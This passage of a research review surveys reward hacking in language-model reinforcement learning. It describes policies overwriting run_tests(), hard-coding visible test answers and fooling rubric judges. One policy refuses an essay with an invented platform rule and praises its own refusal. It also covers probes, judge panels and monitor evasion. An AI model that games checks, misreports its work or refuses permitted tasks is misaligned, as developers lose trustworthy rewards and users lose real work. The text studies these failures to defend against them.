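For a more vulnerable model, low exposure offers some reassurance before training. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number generated in a training run, to measure a policy's propensities. The result covers only known tricks and applies only to that policy, so a developer has to repeat the measurement as the policy changes.

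A second, trusted check during training can reveal new tricks, but using it only occasionally may not stop them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers alternated between a flawed checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker every tenth step was enough when the flaw only held back learning. When the flaw would have made accuracy collapse, they had to use the perfect checker every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the text that triggered the error.

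## Code checked by tests the model can or cannot touch

Running a program looks like the ideal outcome check. A developer gives the program chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. Nobody has to read the code, so headings, confident comments or a lone "{" can't affect the result. Any program that produces the right outputs passes, however unusual its method, and the check usually takes little enough compute to run on every response.

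Checking code with tests can still fail in three ways. The tests may omit cases that the program gets wrong, the policy may be able to alter the tests, or the working environment may contain the answer for the policy to copy.

### Judging code without running it

Running code requires a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can't do damage, so some developers ask a judge to read the code instead. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) shows how much a judge can overlook. An earlier study had trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, one rewarded by tests and the other by a judge. Fetanat had both attempt the same 421 problems again. In the earlier study, under 1% of their programs were invalid Python. This time, 63% and 67% were invalid, mostly because of an extra or mismatched closing bracket, which prevents Python from running the program at all.

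The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, approved 61% of the judge-trained model's invalid programs and 83% of its valid ones. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 128 attempts at a problem succeeds, under three definitions of success.

| Model | Programs with valid syntax | Judge approves | Judge approves and syntax is valid | Program passes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 99.6% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 44.2% |
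| Trained on tests | 37.0% | 95.3% | 66.3% | 30.2% |
| Trained on a judge's verdicts | 33.1% | 96.4% | 66.5% | 28.3% |

The damaged models look almost as good as the original if the judge's approval is the only measure. Fetanat couldn't determine what had damaged them because records of the original files and settings were missing. The model trained on tests was damaged about as badly as the other, so the study is evidence of what a judge will approve but doesn't show how training against a judge affects a model.

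The scores in the last column are low partly because the prompts for 257 of the problems don't give the function name that the tests use, so a correct function with another name fails. When Fetanat supplied the names, the original model's score on these problems rose from 12% to 79%.

### A function that passes three tests and fails a fourth

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) includes a function that Qwen3-8B wrote for a LeetCode problem. In the problem, each attack poisons its target for a fixed number of seconds, and a new attack on a poisoned target restarts the timer. The function has to return the total time the target spends poisoned. The first three rows of the table are the tests the model could see, and the fourth is an extra case that exposes the function's error.

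| Attacks at second | Seconds of poison per attack | Correct total | Function's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 5, 9 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1, 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

In the visible tests, the poison always wears off before the next attack. In the fourth case, the first attack covers seconds 1 to 5 and the second attack extends the poisoning by one second, so the function should add 1. Instead, it subtracts the last poisoned second from the time of the new attack and adds 2 − 5 = −3. With only the three visible tests, the function would earn full reward, and training would make programs like it more likely.

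Khalifa and colleagues class this as an ordinary bug because nothing in the code refers to the test cases. For another problem, the same model wrote a function that lists the visible inputs with their expected outputs and returns 0 for everything else, which they call reward hacking. Hidden tests would catch both functions and deny both the reward, which is all that training on correctness requires. But a developer who wants to measure reward hacking, or to penalise it more than an ordinary bug, also has to look at the code.

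### Tests the policy can overwrite

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) studied what happens when the policy can replace the tests. They trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode problems, giving 3 points for passing and 0.5 for correctly formatted code. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but not that defining a function with that name in its answer would replace the real one. Li and colleagues used the same kind of loophole in their experiment with audits.

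A second copy of the original tests, which the model couldn't touch, provided the ground truth. A response counted as a hack if it passed the model's own version of run_tests() but failed the original tests. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. In every run, hacking became the dominant behavior after about 80 to 100 steps. The trained models hacked in 79% of responses, and in another 14% they solved the problem correctly but replaced the tests anyway. Models trained without the loophole hardly ever hacked.

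The team then tried two remedies that rely on flagging the hacks. One subtracted 3 points from a flagged response, and the other removed the response from the update. The flags came from the ground-truth tests, from a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations) or from Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. The team ran each combination three times.

| Source of the flags | Penalty | Removal from the update |
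|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth tests | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | 0% hacking | One run learned to hack |
| Judge | Hacking suppressed, but weaker coding | Two runs learned to hack, and weaker coding |

Models trained with flags from the ground-truth tests solved more problems than those trained without the loophole, which surprised the team. The judge caught about 85% to 95% of hacks, but only about half of its verdicts were right, so it must also have flagged many legitimate programs. Penalising those programs held back learning. A third approach was to tell the model during training that exploiting the loophole was acceptable, then drop this instruction afterwards. The results were very uneven.

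The success of the test-based penalty is less useful than it looks, because a developer who can run trustworthy tests on every response can use them as the reward, and then there is no loophole to penalise. The result is best read as an upper limit on what a penalty could achieve with perfect information.

To see how much accuracy matters, the team reversed 10% of the ground-truth verdicts at random. One of the three runs with a penalty then learned to hack. The reward values explain how this could happen. A hack that the monitor caught earned 0.5 points and one that it missed earned 3.5, so hacking earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt with success probability p earned 0.5 + 3p, minus an average of 0.3 for false alarms. Hacking therefore earned more than honest attempts on problems that the policy solved less than 20% of the time. A penalty above 3.75 would have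 made hacking earn less even on problems the policy never solved, but it would also have deducted more points for each false alarm.

### The same loophole with more runs

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) showed that three runs per setup were too few. With ten runs and twice as many steps, removing hacks from the update failed in four of the ten runs, even though the ground-truth tests caught every hack. A response that replaced the tests and also solved the problem didn't count as a hack, so it stayed in the update and earned full reward. Training therefore kept reinforcing test replacement and never discouraged it on unsolved problems.

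Penalties from a judge or a probe failed in most runs because the policy learned to write responses that the judge or probe misclassified. Artificial monitors that made random mistakes did as well or better, even when they were initially no more accurate. A policy can't learn to trigger errors that have no pattern, which is again the difference between noise and corruption.

The judge may have looked better in the first study because it flagged hacks so readily. The team set the later judge, Qwen3-235B, to give few false alarms, and in tests before training it caught only about two thirds of hacks. The first probe was also trained on examples of the exploit itself, while the later one was trained on other kinds of deception. Wong and colleagues recommend accepting more false alarms to catch more hacks.

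Training on easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. The model initially solved 20% of the usual problems, and all ten runs learned to hack. On a set where it initially solved 49%, six of ten runs learned to hack, and doubling the training length hardly changed the result. Lyu and colleagues saw the same pattern with answer checkers, where policies exploited loopholes only on hard problems. Rewarding the share of tests passed, instead of requiring all of them to pass, made little difference.

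### A habit learned before reinforcement learning

In these experiments, the policy discovered the exploit during reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues show that a policy can also have the habit before reinforcement learning begins. Their task is the game Countdown, in which a player combines numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives one file containing the problem and another containing the test, returns both, and earns reward if the returned test passes. It can cheat by rewriting the test or by changing the target to a number it can reach. The researchers checked whether solutions were correct with a separate calculation using the original numbers, but they used this check only for measurement.

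Only two of the eight models trained this way learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned models on example solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, before reinforcement learning. They had followed the common practice of keeping every example that passed the test, which left 15,599. Fewer than 200 of these (1.2%) had passed by cheating. Several models that had previously stayed honest began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of problems. Llama-3.1-8B still didn't learn to cheat, and two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time.

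The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat on its own, changed the target. In another experiment with 2,000 examples, raising the share of cheating examples from 5% to 10% or 20% made hacking begin earlier, so the share mattered as well as the size of the dataset.

The data contained these examples because the filter relied on the same test that the model could alter. Removing them with the exact check before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model then solved about 78% of problems, more than with any other remedy. The check runs once over a fixed dataset, so it can take much less compute than checking every response during training.

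Penalties during reinforcement learning also brought cheating below 20%, and the models kept improving at the game. The penalties don't need an answer key, because every cheat in this environment changes a file, and a simple comparison reveals the change. Instructions not to touch the test worked less well. The stricter instruction stopped the cheating, but the share of correct solutions fell to zero.

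Making the test file read-only would prevent the edits, but the models might still cheat in other ways. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. Among the solutions that passed the visible tests, a judge classed 38% of Qwen2.5-7B's as cheating, up from 3% before fine-tuning. The models mostly cheated by writing the visible tests' answers into their code, which doesn't require changing a test. The judge agreed with human labels reasonably well but not perfectly, so the size of the increase is approximate. On harder LeetCode problems, the share was 14%.

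### Many loopholes instead of one

The research group EleutherAI found hacking much harder to produce. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a collection of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own exploitable checking program, and a secure checker grades the same solutions. The difference between the two rewards is a running measure of hacking.

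Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for some. In the training run that EleutherAI shows, the difference between the two rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Many apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs, which passed because the exploitable checker had too few tests. Comparing two checkers therefore makes it hard to tell bugs from hacks, as does comparing visible and hidden tests.

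This seems to conflict with Wong and colleagues' results, since they trained a smaller model from the same family and every run without a remedy learned to hack. The most likely explanation is that their loophole was the same on every problem, so each success reinforced the same behaviour. In djinn, a trick that works on one problem often fails on the next, so a policy has to learn the more general habit of looking for loopholes. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't readily carry that habit from one problem to another.

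A second experiment supports this. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. Without such a prompt, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited about 25%, but Qwen3-32B exploited less than 5%. Qwen3-32B could find loopholes that it mostly didn't exploit unprompted, so a developer can't conclude that a test environment is secure just because one model has trained in it without cheating.

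### Answers left in the environment

Even complete tests that the model cannot touch can reward the wrong skill. Cursor ran into this problem while training Composer 2.5 on synthetic tasks, a stage separate from its training on live feedback. As the model improved, it began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor created harder ones and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2.

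In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase while keeping the rest functional. Composer then has to rebuild the feature, and its reward is based on the feature's tests. This method produces difficult problems that already have tests, but removing every trace of the old code is hard. In one case, Composer recovered details of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. In another, it reconstructed the interface of an external library from compiled code.

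If the recovered code is correct, it will pass any test, hidden or not. That result is accurate, but it rewards the model for searching for leftover code instead of programming. Whether this counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the task. A programmer who lost a file at work might sensibly do the same, but a model trained this way may be less capable when there is no code to find.

Cursor says these workarounds became more sophisticated as the model improved, but it doesn't report how common they were or how much they affected the finished model. The remedy is to prepare the environment more carefully, because adding tests would not help.

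### What hidden and read-only tests achieve

The benchmark *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) compares different levels of access to tests. It gives coding agents tests that contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by violating the description. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary problems, presumably because they couldn't use the tests to find mistakes. Making the tests read-only restored ordinary performance and stopped agents from editing them. This particularly helped with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by changing the tests. Agents could still write special cases for the inputs they saw, or change how the program compares values.

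A developer can get most of both benefits by letting the agent read some of the tests and basing the reward on others that it never sees. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, examined how well such hidden tests detect cheating, but did not train any models. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard problems and held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. On the 145 problems with sound tests, no solution that relied on hard-coded answers passed the hidden tests. One agent altered the test script, but its solution was correct anyway.

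The hidden tests were less effective against partial solutions. Three programs from Claude Code passed every test without solving the problem in general, because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. Such programs may, for example, solve small inputs correctly but return the same number for all large ones. The hidden tests were out of the agents' reach, but they were selected at random from the same collection as the visible tests, so they had the same gaps. Writing the hidden tests separately, with attention to unusual and large inputs, would help more than holding back a larger share of the existing tests.

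Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HackTrace*, also found shortcuts that hidden tests did not catch. They gave Qwen3-8B programming problems with tests it could read but not change, then checked its solutions against 12 hidden cases per problem. In 150 attempts, the model took a shortcut, such as hard-coding the expected outputs, and still passed all the hidden cases.

Incorrect tests cause a different problem, and hiding them doesn't solve it. On the nine remaining problems in *EvilGenie*, the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine, compared with one of the 145 sound problems. When an honest solution can't pass, cheating is the only way to earn the reward. Hiding such tests makes cheating harder, but correct programs can still fail them and go unrewarded.

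A judge that reads the code can catch some of what tests miss. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 recognised every known case of cheating or partial solution on the sound problems, with one false alarm, although there were only 12 such cases among all the problems. But Gabor and colleagues didn't train any agent against this judge, and judges became much less reliable when Wong and colleagues used them to assign penalties. So it is safer to base the reward on hidden tests and have a judge read a sample of the programs that pass, without feeding its verdicts back into training. If the judge finds a shortcut, the developer can repair the tests or clean up the environment.

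## Writing and other open-ended tasks, where only part of the result can be checked

Hidden tests can cover most of what a user wants from a short program, but automatic checks cover much less of what a user wants from an essay or a medical answer. A program can count the words, look for a required heading and confirm that a keyword appears. With more effort, a developer can check facts, such as by looking up a cited paper or comparing a dose with a drug reference. But no answer key can show whether the essay is worth reading or whether the medical answer covers what the patient most needs to know.

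Developers often fill this gap with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for a particular prompt. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is

reward = weight of the criteria met / total weight

Suppose a patient asks whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood-pressure tablets. A rubric might give 5 points for mentioning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, 3 for advising him to ask a pharmacist, and 2 for staying under 200 words. An answer that does the first two in 300 words earns 8 of the 10 points, or 0.8. A program can check the length, but the other two criteria need a judge.

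Charming writing sways a grader less easily when the grader answers narrow questions than when it rates overall quality, but the result depends heavily on who writes the rubric and how. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Policies trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0, while those trained on rubrics written with them scored 35.9.

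### When the grader gives too much credit

A rubric reward can go wrong because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria are incomplete. A team at Scale AI separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same responses with the same rubrics, but its scores were never used as rewards. Differences between the grader's scores and the panel's therefore come from how the rubric was applied, not the rubric's content.

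Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met. They measured what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
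| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The share of new credits that are false can rise even if the policy finds no new way to fool the grader, because false credits make up more of the new ones as genuine improvements run out. But the policy trained with the weak medical grader also got worse on HealthBench, which was not used in training. Its score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the stronger grader was still improving when training ended.

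The weak grader made about seven times as many false-credit errors as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion. For example, an answer might get credit for naming a drug when the criterion also required the dose. They also gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, and for answers that were on the right topic but missed the exact point. A better grader therefore makes fewer errors, but tends to make the same kinds.

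Running the panel takes three calls to frontier models for every criterion, so the team also tried a signal that needs no other model. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers calculate how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak graders' rewards kept rising almost to the end. Moya and colleagues argue that no such statistic can guarantee detection, but a developer could have used this one to judge roughly when to stop.

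### When the rubric leaves something out

The team then asked the panel to compare the medical policy trained with the strong grader to the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original model on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

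The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding something or on the judge verifying that a claim was true. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Someone writing a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it might mislead, so in the ibuprofen example, an answer that adds a false reassurance about kidney disease still earns full marks.

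This evidence is correlational, because the team didn't retrain a policy on rebalanced rubrics. The verdicts on overall quality also came from models instead of doctors, though judges often favour long answers, and that bias would have helped the trained policy. The stronger grader reduced the damage, although no grader can mark an answer down under a criterion missing from the rubric. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak grader, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one.

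### Planting a known bias

An ordinary judge has several biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of the responses it grades, so it's hard to tell when hacking begins or what caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding a bias of their own. Their training environment, CHERRL, calculates

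reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

The clean score comes from a judge applying the rubric. A second judge sets b to 1 if the response contains a planted feature and to 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, and a particular layout. The program logs the two parts separately, so hacking is visible when the total reward climbs while the clean score stalls or falls. Wang and colleagues treat hacking as starting at the step where both the bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature pass set thresholds.

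When trained on HealthBench and VerInstruct (a set of instruction-following tasks), Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature.

| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
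| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means no connection, and a value below 1 means the feature was more common in poor responses. In both datasets, hacking came later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature early if it happens to accompany good work. They had only six runs with one small policy, but the pattern held when they changed the size of the bonus. They think the policy missed the other two biases because it rarely produced those features by chance, which fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a loophole matters only if the policy already uses it.

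The damage was sometimes severe. Training on the clean score raised the HealthBench result from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas training with an added bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The score is called clean because nobody added a bias to it, but it may still have biases of its own. CHERRL therefore shows how a known bias spreads, but not how much hacking an ordinary judge would allow.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for hacking without seeing the clean score. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses at a shortcut and measures how often it occurs. The best version found the hacking in all six runs and dated it to within 20 steps on average, although its date for the layout was 82 steps late. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three runs. The planted features are easy to see when early and late responses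 are compared, but a gradual loss of accuracy would be much harder to spot.

### Judges that reason before they grade

A judge that reasons before giving a score might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores, from 0 to 9, of a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others learned from the reference judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Liu and colleagues then trained policies against the smaller judges and had the reference judge grade the results.

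Every judge that didn't reason led to reward hacking. The policies' rewards approached the maximum while the reference judge's scores eventually fell, and using a larger judge only delayed this. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference judge's scores also rose, with a sharp increase after 700 to 1,000 steps. Based on the scores alone, reasoning seemed to have prevented reward hacking.

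The responses were useless. One user asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, refused, claiming that the platform didn't allow it to write text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note that the refusal was correct and well explained, and an invented rule against essays about habits. Liu and colleagues read 100 of its responses and found the same strategy throughout. They had already included warnings about such tricks in the reference judge's instructions, and adding more didn't help.

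The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with a baseline's. The policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, between OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared responses in pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

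Agreement with the reference judge on ordinary responses didn't predict the failure. The 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 87.8 out of 100 for agreement, slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at 85.9. How the reasoning judges had learned mattered more. When Liu and colleagues trained them without the reference judge's reasoning, policies fooled only the small judges, and the reference judge's scores fell. The small judges may have copied the reference judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so that whatever fooled them fooled it too. That doesn't explain why the same trick fooled GPT-4.1, unless the blind spots are common among language models.

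### Is a panel of judges independent?

Using judges from several model families avoids relying on one company's training data. But the judges can still share errors, as Zhou's panel of mathematics judges did. Liu and colleagues' policy also deceived GPT-4.1, a judge it had never trained against.

*Rubric Dropout* argues that its second judge can be biased, because a fixed bias shifts that judge's scores by a constant and can't create or hide a widening gap between the two judges' scores. This is correct if the bias adds the same amount to every response's score. But if both judges give self-praise higher scores and the policy produces more of it over time, both scores rise together and the gap stays small.

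Disagreement between judges is therefore more informative than agreement. When three strong models all reject something that the training grader accepted, there is probably a real fault. The Scale AI team's figures are underestimates because they exclude any fault that even one panel member overlooked. The team also found that the panel's members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another. That is reassuring about ordinary answers, but it doesn't show how the panel would treat answers from a policy that has learned, over a thousand training steps, to deceive a similar model. The panel also reversed its preference when the team removed the rubric, so agreement among the judges is not enough if they are asked the wrong question.

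Having a person read a sample of responses is a better safeguard against tricks like the invented policy, because nobody who had asked for an essay would have accepted that refusal.

### A sound check on a small part of the task

Instructions about form allow a much more reliable check. A program can test whether a response has at least 300 words, mentions a keyword five times or contains exactly two questions. Persuasive writing can't change the result, but the policy can still meet these requirements while neglecting everything else.

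Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models on prompts that combined a request with one or more verifiable constraints. In one prompt, the request was to work out how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and the constraints were at least 972 words, several keywords and at least six highlighted passages. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never solved the problem.

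Their remedy adds a reward model. A response that passes the check gains 1 point if the reward model scores it above 7, which is about average, and loses 0.5 otherwise. Responses that fail the check get no adjustment. The table gives results for a model based on Llama 3.1. IFEval tests familiar kinds of constraint, and IFBench tests new ones. AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge to compare the model's answers to general prompts with a baseline's.

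| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Check only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Check and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The reward model preserved most of the general quality but cost three quarters of the improvement on IFBench.

Part of this trade-off is unavoidable. A model that must begin each word of a summary with the next letter of the alphabet will usually write a worse summary. But much of the quality is lost because the model neglects the rest of the task. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in which judges gave the model's answer to one request 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model's whole reply was "No." followed by the digits 0 to 4. The checking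 program passed this reply, but the judges gave it 2.00.

Yoon and colleagues found that frontier models with higher scores for following constraints tended to give worse answers to the underlying request. They also found that three OLMo 3 models followed more constraints but gave worse answers after reinforcement learning that included constraint checks. That training also included other tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

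### Paying for quality only when the check passes

In their own experiments, published in October 2026, Yoon and colleagues trained five versions of small Qwen3 and Tülu models on the check alone. On average, the share of IFBench prompts with all constraints satisfied rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts the models newly passed, and by 1.26 on prompts they passed both before and after training. The second decline came with no gain in passing, because the models could already satisfy those constraints with a better answer.

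One of their remedies is a gated reward with a threshold:

reward = v + 0.1 if v > 0 and s > τ, and v otherwise

Here v is the share of constraints that the response satisfies, s is a judge's score for quality, and τ is that judge's average score. The threshold τ limits how much the policy can gain from the judge, since a response that scores just above it gets the same bonus as one that scores far above it. The small bonus can still be effective because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward among responses that all pass.

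The gate does little when no response in the group both passes and reads well. Suppose a prompt has one constraint and the group contains one reply stuffed with keywords and three sensible replies that miss the constraint. The stuffed reply earns 1 and the others earn 0, so its advantage is +1.73. With Pyatkin and colleagues' deduction, it would earn 0.5 instead, but its advantage would be the same. Hard constraints produce many such groups. This may be why Yoon and colleagues saw the worst decline under check-only training on word-level constraints, which the models found hardest.

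Their preferred method, CALIF, replaces the judge with the likelihood that the original model would write the response given only the request. A string of keywords is a very unlikely answer to a question about flower prices. The method gives the bonus only if this likelihood lies between two values, which come from the original model's responses with and without the constraints, and the reward is zero above the upper value.

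The upper limit matters because likelihood is also open to hacking. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded higher likelihood, a Qwen3-1.7B policy began to repeat itself, since repetition is easy to predict. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Averaged over the five models, CALIF satisfied the constraints on 34.6% of prompts with a quality of 4.59. This table compares it with the gated judge on two of the models:

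| Model | Source of the bonus | Constraints satisfied | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | CALIF | 29.8% | 5.23 |
| Tülu 3 8B | The original model as judge | 28.1% | 4.64 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | 26.9% | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | CALIF | 43.3% | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | The original model as judge | 39.3% | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | 41.0% | 5.32 |

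The judges' small lead in quality may be partly an artefact of using the same grading prompt as the final evaluation. CALIF is also cheaper, but it assumes that the original model answers unconstrained requests well. It cannot reward an answer for being better than the original model's usual work.

A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute for CALIF. When Yoon and colleagues made the penalty strong enough to restore Qwen3-1.7B's original quality, the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%, compared with 28.8% under CALIF.

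### DeepSeek-R1: a short dose of preference reward

If a request has no constraints, a gate may have nothing to check. DeepSeek-AI uses checks where it can and limits training on preferences, which it confined to the last 400 steps for R1. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based rewards wherever rules can validate an answer, and a reward model for tasks such as creative writing.

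*DeepSeek-R1* describes a training run with the kind of result the company was trying to avoid, in which the reward from the helpfulness model kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The programming tests served as an independent check on training for a different skill. They showed that something had gone wrong, but not whether the chat responses had become worse.

DeepSeek-AI also tried to make the reward model harder to exploit. It built 66,000 pairs of responses, had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair four times in randomised order, and kept only pairs with a clear winner. It matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones. The reward model then scored only the final answer, not the reasoning before it.

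Stopping early limits how far the policy can move towards the reward model's errors, much as Everitt and colleagues' quantilising agent avoids pushing the observed reward to its maximum. It doesn't change the incentive on each chat prompt during those 400 steps. The right number of steps depends on the reward model and the policy, so another developer can't safely copy it without monitoring something like the Codeforces tests.

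### Kimi K2: checkable tasks that train the critic

Moonshot AI used checkable tasks more directly when it trained Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025. For work such as research reports, the model acts as its own critic, according to Kimi's announcement. *Kimi K2*, a summary of the technical report, describes how the model writes several responses to a prompt and the critic compares them in pairs using general, prescriptive and human-written rubrics. The prescriptive rules include bans on opening with praise and on justifying the response, according to a tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean. These bans target the kind of flattery that ChatGPT's users complained about and the self-assessments that fooled Liu and colleagues' judges.

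During training, the model also attempts tasks with checkable answers, and Moonshot AI uses these attempts to keep updating the critic. The critic learns from the current policy's work, including its latest mistakes, instead of from old examples. In this design, outcome checks affect essay grades only by correcting the critic that assigns them.

A critic that is the same model as the policy can still be a weak source of reward. *RLVP* (2026) tested one on agents that had to follow procedural rules, such as reading a file before overwriting it. On tasks where every attempt failed, a fixed rule trained the policy successfully in every run, but the policy learned nothing from the critic. The critic caught every violation, but its false-alarm rate of about 6% made it ineffective as a reward. On rules about intent, which a program can't easily check, the critic was useful for finding violations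 afterwards but collapsed as a training reward. That critic relied on self-reflection alone, so the result isn't direct evidence against Moonshot AI's method, which is meant to reduce such errors.

How much the method helps with writing depends on what carries over from other kinds of task. Practice on mathematics and code could plausibly make the critic better at noticing a false claim or a broken argument in a research report, but it does not train the critic to stop overrating dull essays.

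## Agents that work with tools and simulated users

Airline service requests, unlike essays, can have an answer key, because the airline can say exactly which booking a customer should hold when the conversation ends. Agents handle these requests by talking to the customer and changing records through tool calls, so a developer can grade them by inspecting the records. During training, another language model usually plays the customer. Its approval doesn't count toward the agent's reward, unlike that of Williams and colleagues' simulated users. But the agent still has to learn from the simulated customer what to do, and it could exploit that exchange.

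### Grading a conversation by its database

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated about 20,000 tasks of this kind. Each consists of a set of business rules, a description of what the customer wants, a database in its starting state, and the final state the agent should leave it in. The simulated user gets the description, and the agent gets the rules and a set of tools for reading and changing the database, but neither gets the required final state.

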